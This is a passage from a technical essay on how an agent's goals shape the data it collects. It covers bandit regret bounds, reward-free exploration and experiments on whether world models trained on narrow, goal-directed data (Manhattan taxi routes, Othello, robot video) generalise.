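The writer Gwern Branwen argues in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that being unable to act is a serious handicap for a predictor. Choosing what to learn from is an action, so a system that can run its own experiments will learn faster than one that waits for examples. Suppose a door opens when someone pushes a lever past an unknown point between 0 and 1. An agent that always tries the middle of the remaining range narrows the point down to an interval of about 0.001 in ten pushes. A passive predictor that watches pushes of random strength needs about 2,000 to do as well on average. If it only watches someone push the lever all the way, it can't learn where the point is,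 because the door opens every time.

The example favours agents that choose their data to learn. A reward-seeker that earns 1 whenever the door opens pushes the lever all the way every time, so its data are as uninformative as those of the person in the example. The error-seeker in the pixel grid also chose its data, but it did far worse than an agent that moved at random. A passive predictor can draw on the records of many people with different goals, which may cover much more than a single agent could visit.

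In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue for a passive design for safety reasons. Their proposed "Scientist AI" has a world model that generates theories to explain observations, and an inference system that uses those theories to answer questions and states how uncertain its answers are. It has no goals of its own. When existing data are not enough to decide between theories, the system can help researchers design experiments, but people remain responsible for carrying them out.

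This answers part of Gwern's argument, since the predictor is not limited to data that already exist. But the data it gets still depend on what the researchers want. If they run the experiments that the predictor rates as most informative, the data will resemble an information-seeker's, though they will arrive only as fast as people can work. The data will have the same gaps as a reward-seeker's if researchers run only the experiments that promise a useful product, even though the predictor itself does not seek reward.

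## The data needed for one good policy and for a full model

An agent's goal may be to earn as much reward as possible while it learns, to finish with one good policy, or to finish with a model from which it can compute a good policy for any reward function. These goals require different data, and learning theorists have quantified the differences.

### Earning during the trial or choosing well after it

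In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, every patient who gets a worse treatment suffers for it, so the results during the trial matter. A company that tests formulas for a face cream cares only about the one it finally sells. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, use these examples to distinguish two kinds of regret. Let $\mu_i$ be the average reward of arm $i$ and $\mu^*$ that of the best arm. The agent plays arm $I_t$ in round $t$, and after $n$ rounds it recommends an arm $J_n$. Then

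$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}), \qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

$R_n$ is the cumulative regret, which earlier sections simply called regret, and $r_n$ is the simple regret.

Low cumulative regret guarantees a decent recommendation. If the agent recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often it played each one, its expected simple regret is $\mathbb{E}[R_n]/n$. But it also rules out an extremely good recommendation. Suppose that in every bandit problem with yes-or-no rewards, the agent's expected cumulative regret is at most a constant times some function $g(n)$. Then for any three or more arms with different averages below 1, there is an order of the arms for which

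$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-D\, g(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best two arms and $D$ is a constant that depends on the arms. The order matters because an agent that always plays the first arm has no regret if that arm happens to be the best.

The proof relies on an unlucky run that makes the best and worst options look the same. Suppose three slot machines pay 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the best and the worst have both paid nothing so far. The agent cannot tell these two apart from its data, so for at least one of the two ways of assigning 0.6 and 0.1 to them, it recommends the best machine with probability at most one half. If the agent has played each of these two machines $m$ times, the probability of this unlucky run is $0.4^m \times 0.9^m = 0.36^m$. An agent with low cumulative regret has to keep $m$ small, because if a machine really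 never paid, the agent would earn 0.5 less per play on average than with the middle machine.

If $m$ is $3\ln n$, the probability is about $n^{-3}$, and doubling the number of rounds divides it by about eight. If the agent plays all three machines equally often, $m$ is $n/3$, and doubling the number of rounds squares the probability.

A standard low-regret algorithm is UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the arm with the highest sum of estimated reward and a bonus for uncertainty. Unlike a greedy agent, it never gives up on an arm for good. Its cumulative regret grows like $\ln n$, the best possible rate, so its simple regret can shrink no faster than a power of $n$. An agent that plays all $K$ arms equally often and recommends the one with the highest average has an expected simple regret of at most

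$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (\mu^* - \mu_i)\,\exp\!\big(-m\,(\mu^* - \mu_i)^2\big),$$

where $m$ is the number of times it has played each arm, about $n/K$. This bound shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, while the agent's cumulative regret grows in proportion to $n$.

After a million rounds, a low-regret agent that has played the worst machine $3\ln n \approx 41$ times knows its payout with a standard error of about 0.05. If the agent had tried every machine equally often, the standard error would be about 0.0005, some ninety times smaller. The low-regret agent's estimate is still precise enough to show that the machine is a bad one.

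Bubeck and colleagues stress that their theorem applies to large $n$. At moderate $n$, UCB can give the better recommendation. With 1,000 plays and 100 machines, for example, equal trials allow only ten plays per machine, while UCB can concentrate on the few that look promising. The difference also nearly disappears for the hardest rewards at a given $n$, because the gaps between machines are then too small for even equal trials to resolve. In that case the guarantee for equal trials is of order $\sqrt{K \ln K / n}$, the one for UCB is of order $\sqrt{K \ln n / n}$, and no method can do better than $\tfrac{1}{20}\sqrt{K/n}$.

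### Exploring before there is a reward

Bandits have no dynamics to learn. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) poses the corresponding problem for an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. In the first phase the agent acts for a number of episodes without reward and records what happens. In the second phase it can no longer act, but receives a reward function, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and must compute a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The same data must suffice for every reward function, even one an adversary chooses after the first phase.

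The agent cannot learn the dynamics equally well everywhere, because some states may be almost impossible to reach. It doesn't need to, because a state that no policy reaches with probability above one in a million can add at most $H$ millionths to any policy's return. Jin and colleagues call a state significant at step $h$ if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, and their algorithm ignores the rest.

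1. For each state and step, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise. It runs an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm on this invented reward and keeps the policies that the algorithm tried.
2. It changes each of these policies so that it acts at random once it reaches the target step in the target state, which makes sure that the agent tries every action there.
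3. It collects its data by repeatedly picking one of the stored policies at random and following it for an episode.
4. When the real reward arrives, it estimates the dynamics from the observed frequencies and plans with them.

If $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability that an episode of step 3 includes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, then every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\frac{\Pr^{\pi}(s_h = s,\, a_h = a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \;\le\; 2SAH$$

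for all significant states. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the right-hand side is 8,000. A pair that some policy could reach in every episode therefore turns up in at least one episode in 8,000 on average.

All the exploration in this algorithm comes from reward maximisation. The agent gets broad data because it pursues a long series of different rewards, one for each place it might need to know about. This counts against blaming narrow data on reward-seeking in itself.

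Objectives that sound suitable for exploration can come with much worse guarantees. An R-max agent with no real reward also visits everything it can, but the known bound on the data it needs grows as $H^{11}S^2A/\epsilon^3$. For a policy that maximises the entropy of its state visits, the bound grows as $S^5$. In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) suggest a better target, the sum of the logarithms of the visiting probabilities, $\sum_{s,a,h} \log \mu_h(s,a)$. The logarithm heavily penalises rarely visited state-action pairs. They show that the maximising distribution $\mu^\star$ satisfies $\sum_{s,a,h} \mu^\pi_h(s,a)/\mu^\star_h(s,a) \le SAH$ for every policy $\pi$, so no policy can depend heavily on pairs that the explorer rarely visits.

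### The extra factor of S

Jin and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs at most about $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small, and that every reward-free method needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. For one reward known from the start, the corresponding number is $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$. With 100 states and 4 actions, $S^2A$ is 40,000 and $SA$ is 400, before multiplying by constants and the factors for $H$ and $\epsilon$.

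The difference comes from how much the agent must know about each action. Suppose an action leads to any of 100 states with a probability of about 0.01 each, and the agent tries it 10,000 times. If each state has a fixed value between 0 and 1, the agent only has to estimate a single average, the value of the action, and its standard error is at most 0.005. But if an adversary chooses the values after seeing the agent's estimates, it can assign 1 to every state whose probability the agent has overestimated and 0 to the others. The individual errors then add up to about 0.04 instead of cancelling. To reduce this to 0.005, the agent needs about 64 times as many tries. In general, this multiple is proportional to the number of states the action can lead to.

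The lower bound applies this idea at many intermediate states at once. A branching path lets the agent reach any of them, and each action there leads to many final states with nearly equal probability. For each intermediate state, some reward function makes it worthwhile to go there and choose well, so the agent has to learn the transition distributions at all of them accurately.

Jin and colleagues' lower bound holds even if the dynamics are the same at every step. Ridel and Cohen prove the larger lower bound $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ for dynamics that may change from step to step. Their bound matches the best known algorithm up to logarithmic factors. In the same setting, a single reward requires $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$, which is smaller by a factor of $S$.

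Ridel and Cohen's other result suggests that this factor doesn't come from exploring without knowing the reward. In that result, the reward comes from a fixed class of moderate size, and the agent doesn't see which reward it is until it has finished exploring. The leading term is $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$, the same as for a known reward. A second term, $H^4S^2A/\epsilon$, is smaller only if $\epsilon$ is below $1/(SH)$. With 100 states and 10 steps, that means getting within 0.001 of the best return, so at ordinary accuracies this particular guarantee still includes the factor $S^2$.

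Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, remove the second term for an agent that knows a list of $M$ rewards in advance and wants a good policy for each. Their agent keeps one model of the dynamics for all the rewards. Before each episode it picks one reward to pursue, favouring those whose optimistic and conservative return estimates are furthest apart. It needs about $H^3SA\log M/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and the lower bound is of order $H^3SA\min\{\log M, S\}/\epsilon^2$.

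| What the agent must be able to do | Leading term | Multiple of $H^3/\epsilon^2$ for $S=100$, $A=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Find a good policy for one known reward | $H^3SA/\epsilon^2$ | 400 |
| Find one for each of 1,000 known rewards | $H^3SA\log M/\epsilon^2$ | about 2,800 |
| Find one for any reward at all | $H^3S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | 40,000 |

By this measure, the list would have to contain about $e^{100}$ rewards, a number with 44 digits, before it required as much data as preparing for every reward. Most of the data needed for a full model is for rewards that nobody is likely to specify.

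Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the extra factor of $S$ as data that the agent collects upfront and can reuse. An agent that collected new data for each reward would have used as much after about $S$ rewards. An agent that shares its data between rewards, as Chen and Zhang's does, can handle far more of them with the same amount. Sharing works because a recorded transition is informative about the dynamics whatever the task. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) note in *World Action Planner* that an expert's demonstration, by contrast, shows the right action only for the task the expert was doing.

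### Environments where one reward involves everything

The gap between one reward and all rewards is a fact about tables, in which the agent must learn about each state separately. In a linear Markov decision process, the agent knows a list of $d$ features $\phi(s,a)$ for every state and action, and both the dynamics and the reward are linear in them:

$$P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_h(s'), \qquad r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_h.$$

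The agent can now apply what it learns in one state to others with similar features. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, give an algorithm that prepares for every such reward in about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes when $\epsilon$ is small. They also prove that, in the worst case, finding a good policy for even one fully known reward takes at least on the order of $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Knowing the reward therefore reduces the worst-case number of episodes by at most a factor of about $H^3$.

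The lower bound comes from a problem in which every direction affects the reward, so it has no counterpart to the side room, whose contents don't affect reward. An action is a list of $d$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. The chance of a reward is ½ plus the product of this list with an unknown list $\theta$, and each entry of $\theta$ is either $+\epsilon/\sqrt d$ or $-\epsilon/\sqrt d$, up to a constant. The best action matches all the signs, so the agent must get most of them right. Each sign has such a small effect that testing it takes about $d/\epsilon^2$ tries, so testing all $d$ signs separately takes about $d^2/\epsilon^2$. Wagenmaker and colleagues encode this problem in the dynamics of a linear environment.

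The linear result is consistent with the results for tables, even though a table is a linear environment with one feature for each pair of state and action. With 100 states and 4 actions, $d$ is 400 and $d^2$ is 160,000, which is more than the 40,000 for learning about every reward in a table. Tables are among the easier linear environments of their dimension. The linear result means that learning about one reward can take as much data as learning about all of them, but it doesn't imply that full coverage takes little data.

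### When good behaviour is uninformative

The bounds for a single reward so far require the agent only to find a good policy, however badly it performs while learning. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, consider an agent that must also keep its cumulative regret low. In their example, the best first action leads to a state $s_2$ only with probability $p$, and a worse first action always leads there. The agent has to learn which action is best in $s_2$, where the alternatives differ by $\Delta$. A low-regret agent nearly always takes the best first action, so it sees $s_2$ in about a fraction $p$ of episodes and needs about $1/(p\Delta^2)$ episodes. An agent that takes the worse first action to reach $s_2$ needs only about $1/\Delta^2$.

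With $p = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, these are 10,000 and 100 episodes, so the low-regret agent takes a hundred times longer. A wrong choice in $s_2$ reduces its reward by 0.1, but it reaches $s_2$ in only one episode out of a hundred. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.001 per episode, or 10 over the 10,000 episodes. If the worse first action reduces reward by 0.5 each time, the deliberate explorer loses 50 over its 100 episodes to learn the same thing. The slower agent earns more reward here, although its model of $s_2$ stays poor for much longer.

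*Beyond No Regret* also constructs environments with $S$ states in which a low-regret agent needs exponentially many episodes in $S$ to find the best policy, while the paper's exploring algorithm needs only polynomially many. The gap is that large only when $\epsilon$, and therefore the reward at stake, is exponentially small.

In the worst case over all environments, low-regret algorithms are still as good as any other at finding a good policy. The usual method is to run one and then pick at random one of the policies it used. This reasoning can fail for a particular environment. *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) constructs an environment where converting the regret guarantee in this way suggests a speed of learning that no correct algorithm can reach.

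Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, prove a related separation between finding the best arm and keeping regret low, for bandits in which playing one arm can give information about others. For any whole number $d$, they construct a set of bandit problems with two groups of arms. The arms in one group give low rewards, but those rewards show which arm in the other group is best. Finding the best arm with probability at least ¾ takes between $d$ and $80d$ plays. Any agent that finds the best arm this reliably within $T$ plays has an expected regret of at least $d/128$ on at least one of these problems. A different agent keeps its regret below $8\sqrt{2T\log T}$ for every $T$.

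When $d$ is large and $T$ is much smaller than $d^2$, no agent can do both. With the theorem's constants, this conflict begins only when $d$ reaches tens of millions, so the result is mainly about rates of growth. The result also resembles the example with $s_2$. For large $T$, the second agent's average loss per play is tiny, so it must mostly play arms almost as good as the best one, even though it cannot identify which arm is best.

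### Hard cases and ordinary environments

The bounds that involve $S$ and $A$ describe the hardest environment of a given size. The factor $SA$ for a single reward arises because the reward may depend on any state and any action, so in the hardest case even an agent with one task must gather data almost everywhere. The further factor of $S$ for all rewards arises only when each action can lead to many states. In a maze where every move has at most two possible outcomes, each move's outcome distribution has only one unknown probability, so most of that factor should disappear. If the maze is deterministic, trying each action once in each state reveals the dynamics completely. With 100 states and 4 actions, that takes 400 transitions plus the steps needed to reach each state.

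A single reward can also be much easier than the worst case. *Beyond No Regret* proposes a measure of difficulty that takes into account how far each action falls short of the best one and how easily the agent can reach each state. For a bandit it reduces to

$$\sum_a \min\left\{\frac{1}{\Delta_a^2},\; \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right\},$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the shortfall of arm $a$ and the best arm counts with the shortfall of its closest rival. Suppose there are 100 arms, of which one falls short by 0.05 and 98 by 0.5, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.01. The sum is $98 \times 4 + 2 \times 400 = 1{,}192$, compared with a million if all the arms were nearly equal. The agent saves so much because it learns just enough about 98 of the arms to reject them. To know the average reward of every arm to within 0.01, it would need about the full million.

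## Whether narrow data must give a wrong model elsewhere

The third premise is that a model fitted to narrow data is wrong elsewhere. The obvious objection is that in most real environments, different states share some of the same dynamics. Objects fall in the cellar just as they do in the corridor, so a robot that has only been in the corridor can still predict a fall in the cellar. A tabular model can't generalise this way because it learns about each state only from data about that state.

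In the section on greedy agents, the temperature controller's data fixed only $a - 0.8b = 0.6$ in the law $x' = ax + bu$, but one more observation could determine both parameters. Suppose there is no noise and the input fails once, when $x = 1$, so $u = 0$, and the next state is 1.0. Then $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.5$. If the law has the assumed form, the model is now right for every deviation and every input, including $x = 50$, which is not in the data. This took only one step in which $u$ varied independently of $x$. But if the heater has a maximum power, the same model is wrong for large inputs, and data from small inputs would not show the error.

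### Rules that hold in more than one place

*The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an ordinary neural network finds such rules without help. The agent moves through a maze of 3 × 3 cells, some blocked by walls, to a goal in the top left corner. Every training set contained all possible moves in every maze with a single wall, plus some moves from mazes with two walls. In one version, the two-wall moves were only those along the path to the goal.

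The network still predicted the moves off that path almost perfectly. Predicting a move requires only the agent's position and whether the next cell is a wall. The single-wall mazes had covered all those cases, so the network could apply what it had learned there to the moves missing from the new mazes. An agent trained on the network's simulated moves learned the right action in every cell in most of its 30 runs, while an agent that learned the value of each action directly from the same recorded moves did not. When the data came from only one cell of each new maze, the one farthest from the goal, simulated trajectories of ten steps were enough to find the whole path.

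The advantage disappeared in an open grid where the input gave every position its own arbitrary code. The model could not use the moves from one position to predict those from another, and it fell further behind plain replay of the recorded transitions as the grid grew. Young and colleagues also prove that, in deterministic environments with a known reward, fitting a model first can narrow down the possible value functions more than checking value functions directly against the data, but never does so when the model is a table.

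*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) gives a more general condition for this kind of transfer. The data must cover the inputs to each separate mechanism, and the model must have learned those mechanisms correctly, but the data need not contain every combination of circumstances. Suppose there are ten lamps, each with its own on/off switch. The lamps have 1,024 possible combined states and there are ten switches to press, which makes 10,240 pairs of state and action. But each lamp's next state depends only on whether it is on and whether someone presses its switch, so 40 cases, four per lamp, cover everything. An agent whose reward depends on three of the lamps may never press the other seven switches, and its data then lack the cases in which those switches are pressed. Its model can predict those cases only on the assumption that all the switches work alike.

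A fuse that blows when nine lamps are on would depend on all the lamps together, so an agent that never lights more than three would have no data about it, even if it had seen every lamp both on and off.

Interactions of this kind were the main obstacle in Nam and colleagues' experiments. They trained models on expert demonstrations of four simulated tasks, then tested them in the same environments on eight new tasks that combined familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. Some of the models received the true positions of the objects instead of images. Planning with these models worked at least as well as on the original tasks when the new task only required moving through free space. Planning got worse on all the new tasks that involved handling objects, where the prediction error often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

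### Models that ignore the action

Narrow data can also hide the effect of the action itself. Nam and colleagues point out that a model trained on the data of one policy $\pi$ may settle on

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, a) \approx \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a'),$$

where the right-hand side does not depend on $a$. This is a prediction of what usually happens next when the expert is in charge. If the expert always takes the same action in a state, ignoring the action costs the model nothing there. The Four Rooms model in the first section failed in this way when it had only 150 trajectories.

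One of the four tasks, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block into position. An expert who is far from the block always moves towards it, so the demonstrations rarely show what happens when the robot moves away. Nam and colleagues changed the action while keeping the state fixed, and found that the models' predictions changed least where the expert's behaviour was most predictable. An image-based model trained on Push-T did badly when the new task was to avoid the block, although avoiding it requires only ordinary movement in a plane.

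In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of six video models of robot arms, one on expert demonstrations alone and the other on a broader set that included perturbed, random and unsuccessful actions. Each version received 40,000 training updates. They compared the arm movements in the predicted videos with what a simulator showed for the same actions. All six expert-trained models made larger errors on non-expert actions than on expert ones. Broader data reduced the average error in the arm's movements by between 21% and 47%, depending on the model. The test favoured the broader training set, which contained the same kinds of non-expert action. Even so, the experiment shows that these models could not learn from expert data everything they needed to predict other actions.

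### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The sharpest contrast between goal-directed and undirected data comes from networks that take no actions during training. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind large language models, on routes through Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, but the training data doesn't include the map itself. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and the compass direction of every move between them, and the network learns to predict the next item.

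One dataset contains the shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides. A second contains the shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, which imitate traffic. The third contains random walks, where the destination is wherever the walk stops. The shortest paths resemble a reward-seeker's data, since a driver rewarded for short trips would produce them.

All three networks did very well by ordinary measures. Almost 100% of their top-ranked next moves were legal. The shortest-path model produced the shortest path 97% of the time for new pairs of starting point and destination.

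But legal moves are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. They therefore test longer continuations.

The compression test takes two different routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination, so the same continuations are legal after both. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first route, then checks whether the model gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. The pair fails if any move does not meet that threshold.

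The distinction test takes two routes that lead to different situations and finds the continuations that are legal after the first but not after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of all continuations the model treats this way that are in fact legal after the first route but not after the second.

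Another test replaces some of the model's moves with random legal ones, and the model has to find its way from there. The last three columns of the table give the share of routes that are still valid when 1%, 10% or 50% of moves are replaced.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% | 0% |
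| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 moves. At a detour rate of 1%, about two thirds of such routes would have no detour. The shortest-path model's 69% is therefore roughly what we would expect if almost any detour ruined the route.

The other scores are harder to interpret. A perfect predictor of shortest paths should give a legal but roundabout move a probability close to zero, so it would have low distinction recall even if it contained a perfect map. The compression and distinction tests also use random walks, which only the random-walk model saw in training. Detours pose a milder version of the same problem, because an unfamiliar route might cause errors in a network's estimate of its location even if its map is good.

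Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, a board game. They tested two existing transformers, one trained on championship games, whose players were trying to win, and the other on synthetic games. Without interference, both produced entirely legal games. The championship model scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, and the synthetic model scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the models' own, 5% of the championship model's games stayed legal, compared with 97% of the synthetic model's. But the networks' creators had only about 140,000 championship games and generated 20 million synthetic ones, so the amount of data may explain much of the difference.

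### Inside the Manhattan models

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of their networks had recovered the street map, including the random-walk model, which failed half of its compression tests. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the same networks and disagreed with them about the random-walk model.

For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal activity over multiple visits. They tried to identify intersections on new routes by finding the closest average, and counted an intersection as reliably decoded if this worked on at least 90% of visits. To test whether the network uses this code, they changed its activity to match a different intersection, one next to the destination. If the network uses the code, its next move should be the one that reaches the destination from that intersection. They also tried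 to read from the network which moves are legal and which intersection each possible move would lead to.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections reliably decoded | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where altering the code usually redirects the next move | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection correctly read for a given move | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
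| Intersections with all legal moves correctly read | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |

The random-walk model therefore has a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues attribute its failures to errors about its location on it. The model represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can replace it, and the model makes a move that is legal at that other intersection but not at its true location.

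The compression test measures this weakness. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and correctly decoded the shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes the same and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The network made its errors during the long continuations, after correctly identifying their starting point.

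The network's errors also depended on how much training data it had for a situation, even though its map was almost complete. In the runs that Vafa and colleagues used to reconstruct that map, the network was often still at least 20 moves from its destination after 60 or more moves. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training distribution and 5.4% of the test, but Beckmann and colleagues found that they account for 57% of the illegal moves.

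This analysis revises the claim that the random-walk model lacks a map, but it strengthens the contrast between the data sources. Beckmann and colleagues decoded each network on new routes of the same type as its training routes, so an unfamiliar type of route cannot explain why the two shortest-path models scored so low.

The shortest-path model usually has some information about its location, despite the 12.7% figure. A decoder trained to identify the current intersection did so 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. Beckmann and colleagues also found an internal signal for the direction of the destination in all three networks, and could steer each network by changing that signal. The network trained on shortest paths seems to have learned roughly where it was and which way to head, but much less about the other moves it could make.

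### What else differed between the datasets

The datasets differ in size as well as kind, with 2.9 million sequences of shortest paths, 31 million of noisy shortest paths and 91 million of random walks. The networks also differ in size. Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large network on each dataset and analysed whichever predicted new routes better. This was the small one, with 89 million parameters, for shortest paths and the large one, with 1.5 billion, for the other two.

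Comparing the noisy-path model with the random-walk model removes several of these differences. The two have the same architecture, and the noisy-path model processed more data in total (8.4 billion items against 4.7 billion), because it made five passes through its dataset and the random-walk model made only one. Yet its results are close to those of the shortest-path model. The number of distinct routes may still contribute, since the noisy-path model had only a third as many as the random-walk model. But it had ten times as many as the shortest-path model, and it reliably decoded only 17.1% of intersections, compared with 12.7%. Another threefold increase in routes would have to raise that percentage far more to close the gap with the random-walk model.

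A small network can also learn the map from random walks. Beckmann and colleagues reliably decoded 99.7% of intersections from a network with about as many parameters as the shortest-path model, although it was trained for six passes through the random-walk data.

Comparing with the noisy-path model does not control for where the routes begin. Both sets of shortest paths connect the start and end points of taxi rides, which cluster in busy areas, while each random walk starts at an intersection chosen uniformly from the whole map. Some of the random-walk model's advantage may come from this even spread. The kind of route still looks like the main cause, but the experiment does not completely isolate it.

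In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained networks of the same architecture on a million 4 × 4 grids each. Every grid had new names for its squares, so the networks had to work out the layout from the sequence they were given. One network learned to predict the next step of random walks, and was 98.3% accurate on 5 × 5 grids, which it had never seen. Another received a walk that visited every square exactly once, and learned to give the shortest path between two squares. It was always right on new examples of this kind, but got only 3.6% of paths straight across a 5 × 5 grid right.

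These two networks had different tasks, and finding a shortest path is harder than finding a legal step, so a third network gives a fairer comparison. It began as a copy of the shortest-path network and was then trained further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps describing the grid. It solved 78% of the paths across the larger grid. More varied data helped even when the task stayed the same, though the third network also had more training. Internally, it still computed positions by following the sequence of moves, whereas the network trained only on random walks had formed something like a map.

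### When random actions cover little

Random walks cover Manhattan well partly because they can start anywhere. The typical walk ends only nine moves from its starting point, so a walker who always started at the same corner would learn little about the rest of the island. A robot that acts at random has the same problem if every episode starts in the same position.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained one video model on 200 simulated control tasks and found that signs of prediction error were strongest around the edges of the region that the data covered. They then fine-tuned the model on ten new tasks, with 50 recorded episodes of each, and varied only the source of the episodes. With data from random actions, the predicted videos beat a repeated still image by 2.7 decibels, a standard measure of image accuracy. The margin was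 2.8 with data from expert policies, 3.0 with data from a policy that sought out likely errors, and 3.9 with data from people playing freely. Half the test episodes came from expert policies and half from people, which favours those two sources.

The gap was wider when Hansen and Wang used the model to plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.36 after training on expert data and 0.23 after training on random actions. The random-action score was below the 0.28 the model had reached without any data from the new tasks. Each score comes from only three episodes per task. Still, random actions probably seldom reach the states that matter for solving such tasks, and an expert's data contain many of them.

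## Whether errors off the agent's path matter

The fourth premise is that the errors of a narrow model reduce the agent's reward. Some errors clearly do, such as the robot's belief that the cellar is empty, but mistakes about the side room do not. If most of an environment is like the side room, a reward-seeking agent can have a poor model of the world and still act as well as possible.

### Wrong about states, right about values

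Suppose a robot in a hall can take the left door, which leads to the kitchen, or the right door, which leads to the cellar. Its model wrongly predicts that the right door leads to the attic. The kitchen is worth 1 in future reward, and the cellar and the attic are each worth 0.4. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the left door has a value of 0.9 and the right door 0.36, both in reality and in the model, so the model is right about the value of every policy for choosing a door. Its Kullback–Leibler loss for the right door is infinite because it gives the true outcome probability 0, but knowing the true dynamics would not improve the robot's choice.

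Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such a model value equivalent to the true one. Their definition uses the Bellman operator of a policy $\pi$, which takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and revises it by looking one step ahead:

$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim P}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma v(s') \,\big]$$

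Let $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi$ be the same operator with the learned model in place of the true dynamics and rewards. Value equivalence depends on which policies and which functions matter. If $\Pi$ contains those policies and $\mathcal V$ those functions, the learned model qualifies when

$$\mathcal T_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V.$$

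In the example, $\Pi$ can contain every policy, and $\mathcal V$ every function that gives the cellar and the attic the same value.

The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models qualify. With 100 states and 4 actions, a table of the dynamics has 40,000 transition probabilities. If $\Pi$ contains every policy, a single function $v$ imposes one equation for each state-action pair, or 400 in total. Grimm and colleagues prove that 100 linearly independent functions leave only the true model. The same two numbers, $SA = 400$ and $S^2A = 40{,}000$, appeared for the same reason in the comparison of the data needed for one reward and for every reward.

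However, planning for one task usually involves more than one value function. Many planning methods start with a rough guess at the values and revise it repeatedly, and the model has to be accurate for each guess to guarantee the same result as planning with the true dynamics.

Grimm and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze, a ball-catching game and cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They used models too limited to represent the full dynamics, and those fitted for value equivalence generally led to better policies than those fitted to predict the next state. All the data came from a policy that acted at random, so the experiment is evidence about what a limited model should represent, but it doesn't test whether narrow data are enough.

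### MuZero and the winning button

MuZero learns a model of this kind. One network encodes the current observation as a list of numbers, the latent state. A dynamics network takes a latent state and an action and produces the next latent state and a reward. A prediction network estimates a policy and a value for each latent state.

To train these networks, MuZero takes a stretch of real experience and runs its model through the same actions. At every step it penalises three kinds of error:

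- the difference between the predicted reward and the reward it received
- the difference between the predicted policy and how often its tree search tried each action
- the difference between the predicted value and the rewards of the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what follows

The loss contains no term for reconstructing the observation, so two situations that differ only in ways that never affect reward can share a latent state.

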